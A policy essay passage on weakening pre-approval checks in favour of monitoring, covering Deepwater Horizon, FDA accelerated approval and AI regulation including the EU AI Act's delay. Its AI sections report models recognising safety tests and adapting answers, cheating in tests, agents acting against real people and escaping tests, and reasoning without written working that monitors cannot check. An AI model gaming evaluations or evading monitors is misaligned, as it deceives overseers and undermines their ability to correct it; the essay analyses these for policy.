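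The agency had already written a full environmental statement on selling drilling leases across a large part of the Gulf, and a shorter assessment of the sale in which BP bought this lease. In principle, it didn't need to repeat that work for each well. But the earlier documents didn't seriously examine a spill as large as the one that followed, and the exclusion removed the last chance to notice the gap. The law also gave the agency only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, which left little time for a proper assessment.

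On 20 April 2010 the well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The national commission that investigated concluded in January 2011 that the agency had done no meaningful environmental review of the risks of drilling this well. But it blamed the blowout on a series of mistakes by BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton, along with weak safety regulation, rather than on the exclusion. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the cement had failed, and no federal rule required that test or explained how to do it.

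An impact statement written a year earlier might have made BP and the government ask how they would stop a leak at that depth, which they instead worked out by trial and error while the oil flowed. It could hardly have predicted a bad batch of cement, so the exclusion probably affected the size of the disaster more than its cause. Monitoring was also weak, as the commission found that the agency's inspectors were too few and poorly trained. In August 2010, after the spill, the Interior Department restricted the use of exclusions for deepwater drilling, which restored part of the pre-approval check.

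### Europe's acceleration areas

The European Union has tried to exempt projects from review while still studying their environmental effects. Its revised renewable energy directive of 2023 required member states to designate "acceleration areas" by February 2026, in places where wind farms, solar parks or similar projects are unlikely to do significant environmental harm. A government must first assess the environmental effects of the plan for the whole area. It must also leave out protected nature sites and major bird migration routes, except for built surfaces such as roofs and car parks, and set mitigation rules for each area.

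A developer who follows those rules normally needs no separate environmental assessment. Officials have 45 days to screen the application, or 30 for small installations, and can still demand a full assessment if the project is highly likely to have significant effects that the plan didn't foresee. In justified circumstances, a country may exempt wind and solar projects from that full assessment, but the developer must then reduce the harm or pay compensation. The entire permitting process for a project on land should take no more than a year.

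The European system relies more on geography, and less on an official's opinion of the design, than the American reactor exclusion does. It can still fail as the Gulf reviews did, if the area-wide study misses something that matters at one site. Forty-five days is also a short time to find something like a bat colony.

However, the directive ties part of the exemption to monitoring. Countries may let developers try mitigation measures whose effectiveness isn't yet well established, but only in pilot projects, for a limited time and under close monitoring. For example, if a wind farm relies on a new camera system that stops the blades when an eagle approaches, someone must track how many eagles are killed, and the authorities must act immediately if the system doesn't work.

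## Drugs approved first and tested later

The European pilot projects let developers rely on an unproven safeguard, provided they find out afterwards whether it works. US drug companies have had a similar arrangement since 1992, when the FDA introduced accelerated approval in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. The FDA approves a drug for a serious disease on early or indirect evidence, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the drug helps patients. But for thirty years, the FDA had little power to make companies finish the trial on time, or even start it.

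### What each side gives up

The indirect evidence is usually a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For cancer drugs, it is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Doctors can measure this within months, often without a comparison group, while proving that patients live longer can take years. FDA's *Project Confirm*, the agency's account of its cancer approvals, reports that approving drugs on early evidence saved a median of 3.1 years.

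Accelerated approval saves time mostly by letting companies sell a drug before the longer trial has finished, with very little coming from faster reviews. In effect, the FDA turns a pre-approval check into post-approval monitoring. Ronnebaum, in *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, found that accelerated approval shortened the FDA's review of priority drugs by a median of only half a month.

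*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that getting cancer drugs before the confirmatory trials, instead of after, gave patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, a total of about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. It puts the added cost to Medicare at $20.1 billion. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gain in years of life. Fewer than half of the 179,000 patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17 percent took one for a use that later lost its approval. Doctors need the confirmatory trials to tell the few very successful drugs from the rest.

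Zepzelca, a drug for small-cell lung cancer, was one of the failures. In June 2020 the FDA approved it for patients whose cancer had grown despite chemotherapy, because it shrank some tumours. The confirmatory trial assigned 724 such patients at random to Zepzelca, a combination treatment or ordinary chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew this use on 30 September 2026, more than six years after approving it, as Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports. (Severe side effects from treatment were much rarer with Zepzelca alone, at 35 percent against 64 percent, so some patients may have preferred it anyway.)

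### Why the promise is weak

If a confirmatory trial is two years late, the FDA can withdraw the drug or wait. Withdrawal takes a treatment away from seriously ill people who may be benefiting from it. Before 2022 it also required a process that a speaker in RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval program* called "quite prolonged and legalistic". So the FDA will usually wait, and the company can foresee this when it decides how quickly to run the trial.

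Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year, and there is a 30 percent chance that its trial will fail and the company will have to stop selling it. Delaying the result by a year brings in an extra $200 million if the trial is going to fail, but nothing extra if it is going to succeed, because a successful drug stays on sale with or without the delay. On average, the delay is worth $60 million.

If the drug works, the company can expect another $1 billion of profit, so losing the drug for lateness would cost it $700 million on average. A 9 percent chance of that punishment would be enough to cancel the gain from delay. But in seven cases out of ten, the FDA would be taking away a drug that works.

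Before approval, the company loses by waiting. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo gave up seeking accelerated approval for another lung cancer drug after the FDA indicated that their data wouldn't support it (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*). The FDA didn't have to withdraw a drug that people were already buying.

Approval also makes the confirmatory trial harder to run, because patients have little reason to join a study in which they might get a placebo if their doctor can already prescribe the drug. The FDA explains that companies therefore often run the trial in patients at an earlier stage of treatment.

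If companies do stall, those with doubtful drugs should be slowest, because they gain more from delay when failure is more likely. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found such a pattern among 102 cancer uses that eventually won full approval. Full approval tended to take longer when the drug had shown low benefit or raised safety concerns at first approval, and less time when the confirmatory trial showed high benefit. This doesn't prove that anyone stalled, since a small benefit also takes a larger or longer trial to detect.

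### How late the trials were

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined drugs that the FDA granted accelerated approval between January 2012 and July 2021. The agency had required 177 follow-up trials for 140 approved uses (one drug can have several). By mid-September 2021, 100 of the trials were complete or due, and 54 of those had missed their deadline.

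Half of the 54 late trials had since met the FDA's requirement, typically about a year late. In three cases, companies had given up the approved use. The other 24 trials were still unfinished, at a median of 1.8 years past the deadline. Cancer trials were late less often (39 of 84) than trials for other diseases (15 of 16). The study couldn't establish whether trials were late because of deliberate delay, trouble finding patients, or something else.

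The health department's inspector general reported a lower figure in September 2022 in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Of 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those 104 (34 percent) had at least one trial past its original due date. This figure is lower than 54 percent partly because it leaves out trials that companies finished late and includes unfinished ones that weren't yet due.

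Four of the 35 approvals had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years overdue. From 2018 to 2021, public insurance spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs with these approvals.

### Aduhelm and its nine-year deadline

The inspector general had started looking into accelerated approval because of Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but scientists disagreed about whether this slowed the disease. The FDA's advisory committee voted against approval, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval*. The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021.

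The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete the confirmatory trial, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*. Biogen could therefore have sold an unconfirmed drug until 2030 without missing the deadline, and a count of late trials would not include this kind of delay. Nine years was unusually long, as the median in the data from Deshmukh and colleagues was 3.5 years. However, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that, among the confirmatory trials it covers, the FDA allowed more than five years for 34.2 percent. The figure for China was 2.9 percent, although most Chinese review reports gave no definite deadline.

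Medicare had more leverage over Biogen than the FDA did. In 2022 it decided to pay for Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials. *A review of public comments* found that most people who commented on the proposed decision thought evidence of benefit was lacking. Without ordinary Medicare coverage, the drug had few buyers, so Biogen had little to gain from keeping it on the market. The application ended on 1 November 2024 without full approval, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

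The HHS inspector general's January 2025 report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and identified concerns about three drugs. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both. Two are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation closed in May 2026 without action. Such a rule would have strengthened the check before approval, when the agency has the most power.

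### Starting the trial before approval

FDA regulations had long said that confirmatory trials should be under way at the time of approval. But if a drug met the other criteria and its trial hadn't started, "we couldn't say no", said a speaker quoted by RAPS. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a company have its trial under way before approval. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently.

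*Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the FDA's January 2025 proposal for when a trial counts as "under way". The company must have begun enrolling patients and set a realistic completion date. Its progress and plans must also give the FDA enough reason to expect the trial to finish on time. The agency can also set enrolment targets and other milestones.

The reform makes the company start its confirmatory trial while the FDA can still refuse approval. It also lets the company recruit some patients before they can get the drug from a pharmacy. Pink Sheet's *US FDA says confirmatory trials should start before accelerated approval* cites FDA data showing that cancer drugs won full approval nearly two years earlier if the trial was already under way at accelerated approval. Differences between companies may explain some of that gap. Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's leading cancer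 official, said that trouble arose with poorly funded companies trying to enter the market on one small study. Those companies would probably have been slow even if they had started their trials earlier.

The FDA seems to be using its new power, at least for cancer drugs. FDA's *Ongoing* lists the cancer uses still awaiting confirmation in mid-2026. For six of the ten newest entries, the requirement refers to a trial that was already under way. Three of the other four require the company to "complete" a trial, which suggests that trial had also started.

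A prompt trial can still be a weak one. One of the FDA's requirements for Bizengri, a drug for a rare form of pancreatic cancer, is to measure tumour responses in at least 50 patients, which is the same kind of evidence that supported its approval. That may be the best evidence available for such a rare disease, but the FDA doesn't accept it only for rare diseases. Naci and colleagues cite research showing that surrogate endpoints, such as tumour response, were also used to confirm the benefit in more than half of accelerated approvals. The FDA can therefore count a drug as confirmed without proof that it lengthens life.

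### Confirmed, pending and overdue in 2026

According to Ronnebaum, companies had confirmed a benefit for 60 percent of the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2025. Trials were still running for 26 percent, and the other 14 percent had lost their approval. More than half of the withdrawals were for lack of benefit, while 3 percent of all the approvals were withdrawn because the company had never run the trial. Companies themselves requested 92 percent of the withdrawals, which looks more cooperative than the theory predicts, although a company has much less to defend once its trial has failed.

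Long delays seem to have become less common. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 confirmatory requirements overdue in January 2026, by a median of about 4.6 months. In 2021, Deshmukh and colleagues also found 24 unfinished late trials, but the median delay was 1.8 years. The two counts cover different approvals, so the comparison is rough. Some old cases may also have disappeared because companies gave up the drug instead of finishing the trial. Seven of the 24 requirements in 2026 were more than a year late, and one was almost five years late. The largest group affected was about 35,000 Americans eligible for one lung cancer drug.

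The time from accelerated to full approval also seems to have fallen. Ronnebaum gives a mean of 57.0 months for 1992 to 2014 and 37.8 months for 2015 to 2025. But these averages include only confirmed uses, and the slowest recent trials haven't finished.

Suppose the FDA approves ten drugs every January, of which five take three years to confirm and five take seven. The true average is 60 months. At the end of 2025, a researcher looks at the drugs approved since January 2015. Companies have confirmed 40 of the fast drugs and 20 of the slow ones, and the average for those 60 is 52 months. The average appears to have fallen by eight months, although no trial has become faster.

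The distortion is larger when approvals are increasing, because a larger share of the drugs are recent. The FDA granted 59 accelerated approvals in the decade to 2011 and 167 in the decade to 2021, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Only 51 of those 167 had received full approval by the end of 2021.

Trials for drugs approved from 2021 to 2025 are scheduled to take 46.5 months on average, which is a better guide to recent speed. That is still shorter than 57.0 months, so some of the improvement is probably real. However, the 46.5 months is a forecast, and companies have often missed their dates. If trials of the best drugs tend to finish first, the pending trials will probably include a larger share of failures than the finished ones.

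### Later studies without the new safeguards

The reform suggests that a regulator can safely postpone more checking if it makes the company begin the later check before approval. But the new powers apply only to accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a July 2026 study of cancer drugs approved over two decades. Most of the approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to further uses based on surrogate endpoints. A regular approval doesn't depend on a confirmatory trial, so the FDA can accept indirect evidence without the company promising a later check.

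The FDA also orders many other studies after approval, for example to investigate a serious risk or to test a drug in children. Companies have a better record across this wider set than on confirmatory trials alone. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* that 70 percent of 1,636 open requirements were on schedule in fiscal year 2024. Research from July 2026, described in RAPS's *Study*, found that companies had completed their required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs.

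The 70 percent includes many studies that have had little time to fall behind. Of the requirements the FDA set in 2024, 87 percent were still pending. Of those set in 2018, 35 percent were complete and 24 percent were delayed. Even a completed study may come too late for patients who took the drug in the meantime.

FDA experts argued against approving Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, partly because the safety data were limited. The agency approved it in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer carry out a safety study lasting several years. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). The FDA has since identified dozens of cases in which the drug possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the side effects the study was meant to examine.

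## How far the comparison with drugs and reactors holds for AI

A drug company may spend years recruiting patients for a safety study, as with Tavneos. Monitoring ought to be much easier for AI, because a company that runs a popular model on its own servers can record millions of conversations a day. But AI is harder to regulate in other ways. Developers keep changing their models after release, nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and few models have ever needed official approval. These differences affect which checks are easy to cut.

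### Testing, monitoring, incident reports and audits

In pre-release testing, a developer's staff try to get a new model to do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or deceive its users. Outsiders sometimes test it too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years. The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI found a general way past the model's safety rules. METR, an independent evaluator, had a month's access to unreleased models at four companies. Developers publish each model with a "system card", which Gadinis compares to the leaflet in a box of medicine.

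Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and only in the version they receive. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies decide for each release whether to give outsiders access, and any access comes under a confidentiality agreement.

After release, the developer usually monitors the model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical method, in which one AI model reviews the actions and written reasoning of another and can stop it before it does harm. The monitor looks for mistakes and unauthorised actions. Many of the techniques are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that their limits are poorly understood.

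Companies send incident reports to a regulator. California, for example, gives the largest developers 15 days to report a serious incident. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, so this duty depends on how well they monitor their systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, recommends that companies also report near misses.

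An outside auditor examines the company more than the model, checking whether staff ran the tests they promised and acted on the results. Gadinis considers such audits the missing piece, because nobody independent checks that companies follow their own procedures. California had just registered its first auditors when he wrote in September 2026, but he saw no written standard for them to audit against. If the companies pay the auditors, the auditors may go easy on them, as credit-rating agencies did with their clients before the 2008 financial crisis. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would instead put independent examiners inside AI companies, rather like the NRC's resident inspectors.

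Many AI safety checks happen inside private companies, so a company might halve its monitoring team without outsiders finding out. The NRC at least published the hours it planned to cut from inspections.

### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers the testers want and behave differently with customers. A drug cannot do this, and the nearest equivalent is a nuclear plant operator who makes repairs because an inspection is due.

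AISI has also caught models cheating in its tests, and treats its count as a minimum because its detector misses some cases. One test was impossible to solve because of a set-up error, and the model's persistent attempts to cheat set off a security alert.

A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though a bad one should still worry people. This is a better argument for realistic tests, which cost more and take longer, than for less testing, though developers in a hurry could use it to justify testing less.

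The tests still produce useful information. In December 2025 the British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, though the testers could get past the protections of every system they tested.

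Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a test of their hacking abilities. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI suspended these pre-release checks for safety rather than speed, and by 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work.

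### Cheap monitoring is also cheap to weaken

Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are dangerous. An automatic monitor checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to human reviewers, who need five minutes for each.

| | Sensitive setting | Relaxed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations flagged | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 |
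| Reviewers needed, at 8 hours a day | 105 | 11 |

If the automatic part is cheap, reviewers account for most of the cost. The company could do without about 90 percent of them by changing one setting. It would then miss 40 dangerous conversations a day instead of 10, yet its incident figures would improve. The NRC's commissioners had to vote on their cut, but one manager could decide on this one.

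Monitoring can also weaken even if nobody changes its settings. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. By December 2026 the warning looked justified. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports for AISI that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

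In one AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A monitor that relies on written working has nothing to check in such a case, though AISI still considers monitoring useful.

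The monitoring budget stays the same and the protection shrinks, as happened when the pump industry outgrew its inspectors. Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to consider how their design choices affect monitoring. A company that makes its model faster by having it write less might weaken monitoring considerably, and its managers might see the change only as a product improvement.

### A product that keeps changing

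A drug stays the same after the FDA approves it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by an American policy research group, contrasts this with AI systems, which change with updates and new data. A developer might test a model in March, then retrain it and connect it to the internet by June, while a customer adapts it to collect debts. The March results would then be a poor guide to how the system behaves in June, which is why the Council on Foreign Relations article warns against relying on certification at a single point in time.

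The regulator has to decide which changes to a model need a new approval. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024), the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, writes that if the rule covers too much, staff have so many reviews that they miss real dangers, and if it covers too little, risky models escape review. Suppose 20 companies each release two new models and 24 updates a year. Reviewing only the new models would mean 40 reviews, but reviewing the updates as well would mean 520. A regulator with that many reviews would soon look for classes of update to exempt, much as US agencies exempt classes of building project.

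Delay also takes up a larger share of an AI product's life than of a drug's. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay against licensing, notes that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. The FDA's standard ten-month review would use up most or all of that time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of up to 30 days, at first voluntary and later compulsory. A 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 percent of a model's life. AI companies therefore have even more reason than drug companies to lobby against long checks before release. Frequent changes make monitoring more valuable to the public but give companies no new reason to pay for it.

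Release is also a less natural dividing line for AI than for drugs. Companies can use a new model internally before they sell it, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that risks now emerge during development. A test just before release would come too late for those risks. *Certified Safe* would therefore require a developer to get the regulator's permission before it starts training a large model.

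### Recalling a model

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died by then, as *Certified Safe* recounts.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, which runs only on servers under its control, much faster than that. In June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Monitoring can therefore lead to a quicker recall for hosted models than for any drug, which makes monitoring more worth protecting. The possibility of a quick recall also gives a government in a hurry a defensible reason to shorten the tests before release.

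Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as a file that anyone can download and run. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the law to make developers and hosting sites suspend or retire a harmful model. This would stop new downloads from those sites but leave existing copies in use. If 100,000 people had the file and 95 percent of them deleted it on request, 5,000 copies would remain. People who wanted to use the model to do harm would be the least likely to delete it.

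The developer also has no logs from those copies, since they run on other people's machines. So there is very little monitoring to cut, and the pre-release test is almost the only protection. By Shavell's reasoning about irreversible harm, that test should be stricter than for a hosted model. Incident reports still have some value, because they can be used to warn likely victims and to decide what to test for in the next model.

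### Harm that is hard to trace or count

Suppose a small firm's AI assistant pays a forged invoice. One company trained the underlying model, another adapted it for accounting, and the firm wrote the instructions. Each can plausibly blame the others. AI Now describes proving what caused a harm as a significant barrier to AI liability, and *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability.

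The pump regulator's director had to fear a later scandal. That fear mostly disappears when nobody can connect the harm to a particular AI model, which makes monitoring easier to cut. Weak monitoring also makes harm harder to trace, so after one cut, officials risk less blame for ordering another.

Drug regulators can also count harms in a way that AI regulators can't yet. Liver damage from a drug is a known event with a known range of consequences. Carpenter writes the total harm up to time t as a simple sum:

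X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the harm caused by one event. To estimate future harm, a regulator needs to know how often the events happen and how the harm varies between them. For advanced AI, the variation in harm is harder to estimate, because the worst events may never have happened.

Suppose a regulator receives 20 incident reports in a year, each about a $50,000 loss, but one incident in 10,000 would cost $100 billion. The true average cost per incident is then about $10 million, 200 times the reported loss, yet there is a 99.8 percent chance that none of the 20 incidents was a $100 billion one. A politician who looked only at the reports could reasonably conclude that both testing and monitoring were excessive.

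### Should AI need approval like a drug?

Most AI models have never needed permission from anyone outside the company before release. Exceptions include medical devices that contain AI, which the FDA approves. The lack of a binding approval makes pre-release checks easier to cut, because a company can drop a voluntary test without any change in the law.

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced AI models only once they were "proven safe", as with drugs. In July another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). In October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an approval system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

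According to Carpenter's essay, such a system is feasible only if a regulator can identify the product and the company responsible, notice that the company is developing something new, see the results of its tests, and count the harms. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well, partly because of a century of regulation and medical research. AI meets them less well. Carpenter sees the main obstacles as the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions and the lack of established warning signs of catastrophe.

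He leaves open the possibility of approval. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that a regulator might be able to detect it, and testers could probe a model for weaknesses, much as financial regulators test how banks would cope with a crisis. He suggests governments could start with registration and incident reports and learn from those what an approval test should contain.

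AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute disagree about where approval belongs. AI Now takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, but it thinks the FDA's approach works best for a specific application, such as a hiring tool, because a regulator can ask whether it does its job and whom it harms. Nobody can list all the uses of the underlying general model in advance, so AI Now asks at least for thorough documentation of that model.

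The Ada Lovelace Institute wants to require approval for both the general model and its high-risk uses. If 5,000 products depend on one model, a single fault in it can affect all of them. Both arguments seem right. A regulator might be able to test a general model for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave the rest to checks on each application.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes requiring approval largely because of the harm delay can do. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol, a heart drug, three years after Europe did, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to such drugs. It argues that officials are too cautious because they are blamed for a harmful drug but not for deaths while a good one awaits approval, and that delaying an AI model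 could hold back medicine, cybersecurity and much of the economy at once. It also argues that large companies can afford the lawyers and the wait but start-ups can't, and that requiring a licence for software that produces speech may violate the US constitution.

The essay is right about officials' incentives, but how much harm a review does depends on how long it takes. A thirty-day review would take a small fraction of the time lost in the beta-blocker delay, if the regulator met the deadline. The FDA's slow reviews in the early 1990s suggest that it might not. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that compliance costs could favour large companies and suggests lighter requirements for small ones. *Certified Safe* would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which would exclude most start-ups.

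Carpenter thinks approval is more feasible when an industry has few producers, which is roughly the outcome that opponents of licensing fear. Lorica (2026), another opponent of new rules, prefers to apply existing law in each industry and asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would decide that a model is safe enough. Supporters of approval don't yet have a good answer, since researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the risks.

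### Relying on monitoring instead

Several facts support monitoring AI models in use rather than delaying their release. A fault that appears once in a million conversations has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000. At 10 million conversations a day, it would appear about ten times daily. Monitoring also covers the version people are using, including recent updates, and customers use models differently from how testers do. The developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours.

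It can also limit the damage by releasing a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, and it widened access in July. Under this approach, patients and businesses get the benefits sooner, and the government learns from evidence instead of guesses. American drug regulation developed in a similar order, with a 1906 law that let officials act only against drugs already on sale, followed by approval before sale in 1938. Carpenter adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than drug rules, because fewer institutions have grown up around them.

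This case is strong for an ordinary hosted chatbot, where monitoring after release may well be better than a long approval process. It fails for downloadable models and for any harm so severe that even one occurrence is unacceptable. It also depends on monitors being able to see what a model is doing, which AISI's results suggest is getting harder.

The other weakness is that companies have less motivation to finish safety work after release. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies. A government could copy the reform of accelerated approval by requiring monitoring to be running before release. But it would then need the power to stop a release, which opponents of approval don't want it to have.

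The power to withhold approval also helps after release. Carpenter points out that drug companies behave well in front of the FDA largely because they will need its approval for their next product. AI companies release new models so often that a regulator with this power over the next model would have even more influence over how they monitor the last. A regulator without it would have to rely on penalties such as fines, which AI Now says the largest technology companies build into their budgets.

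## What the European Union postponed and loosened in its AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires checks on risky AI systems both before and after sale, and lets regulators fine companies that skip them. Most of the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 or later. The delay formally covers only the checks before sale, but monitoring and incident reporting are probably on hold too. The EU kept to its timetable for rules on the most powerful AI models, and its enforcers soon asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests.

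### Two sets of duties

A system counts as high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. It also counts if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a toy, that already needs an outside safety assessment.

Before a firm sells software for ranking job applicants, it must manage the risks, test the software's accuracy, check its training data for bias and write technical documentation. It must then assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and enter it in an EU database. This is a pre-approval check, but usually a mild one, because the firm does the assessment itself. Among systems for the listed purposes, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on people's rights before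 using them.

The European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) requires the firm, once it has sold a system, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. If the system causes a serious incident, the firm normally has 15 days to report it.

General-purpose AI models have separate rules. Developers must document their models and have a policy on copyright. Because the most powerful models may pose "systemic risk", their developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. No authority has to approve such a model before release. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't enforce them for another year.

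### The new dates

The law that amended the AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament passed a changed version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

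For systems with a listed purpose, the requirements now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year late. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own decision that technical standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. If the standards are late again, the EU will need another law to postpone the requirements further.

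The delay also has a lasting effect. A company that starts selling a high-risk system before the new date can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act already exempted older systems in this way, but the cut-off has moved along with the start date. Suppose companies launch 50 new systems a month for listed purposes. In 16 months that makes 800 systems that may never need an assessment. AI products change often, so many of them will lose the exemption eventually. But a company now has a reason to hurry a launch and to describe later changes as minor. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

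### Narrower definitions and lighter paperwork

The law narrows the term "safety component", so fewer products will count as containing high-risk AI. For example, an AI feature in the painkiller pump could predict when the battery will need charging. The maker could call this a convenience, which the new definition excludes. But if a wrong prediction could stop the pump and harm the patient, the feature still counts, because the definition also includes AI whose failure would endanger health or safety. The change should do little harm if makers classify their products honestly. As with the American exemptions for whole classes of building project, the effect depends largely on who applies the definition, and the maker applies it first.

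Most of the AI Act will not apply to robots and other machines, which the EU's machinery law will cover instead. The Commission must add requirements to that law, including monitoring and incident reports, that give consistent protection and apply by August 2028. Parliament had wanted to treat all product laws this way, but the final text does so only for machinery. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which concerns medical devices, would change the AI Act's list of product laws again. For products still covered by the AI Act, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing law already protects people equally well, so that companies can skip the matching duty in the Act.

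Under the 2024 Act, a company may decide that its system isn't high-risk even though the system's purpose is on the Act's high-risk list, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The company must still register the system. The Commission wanted to drop this duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it, according to the law firm Cooley. They did shorten the entry, which no longer has to summarise the company's reasons or list the countries where the system is on sale. Regulators lose little, because the company must still record its reasoning and show it to them on request, but journalists using the database will find it harder to spot a weak justification.

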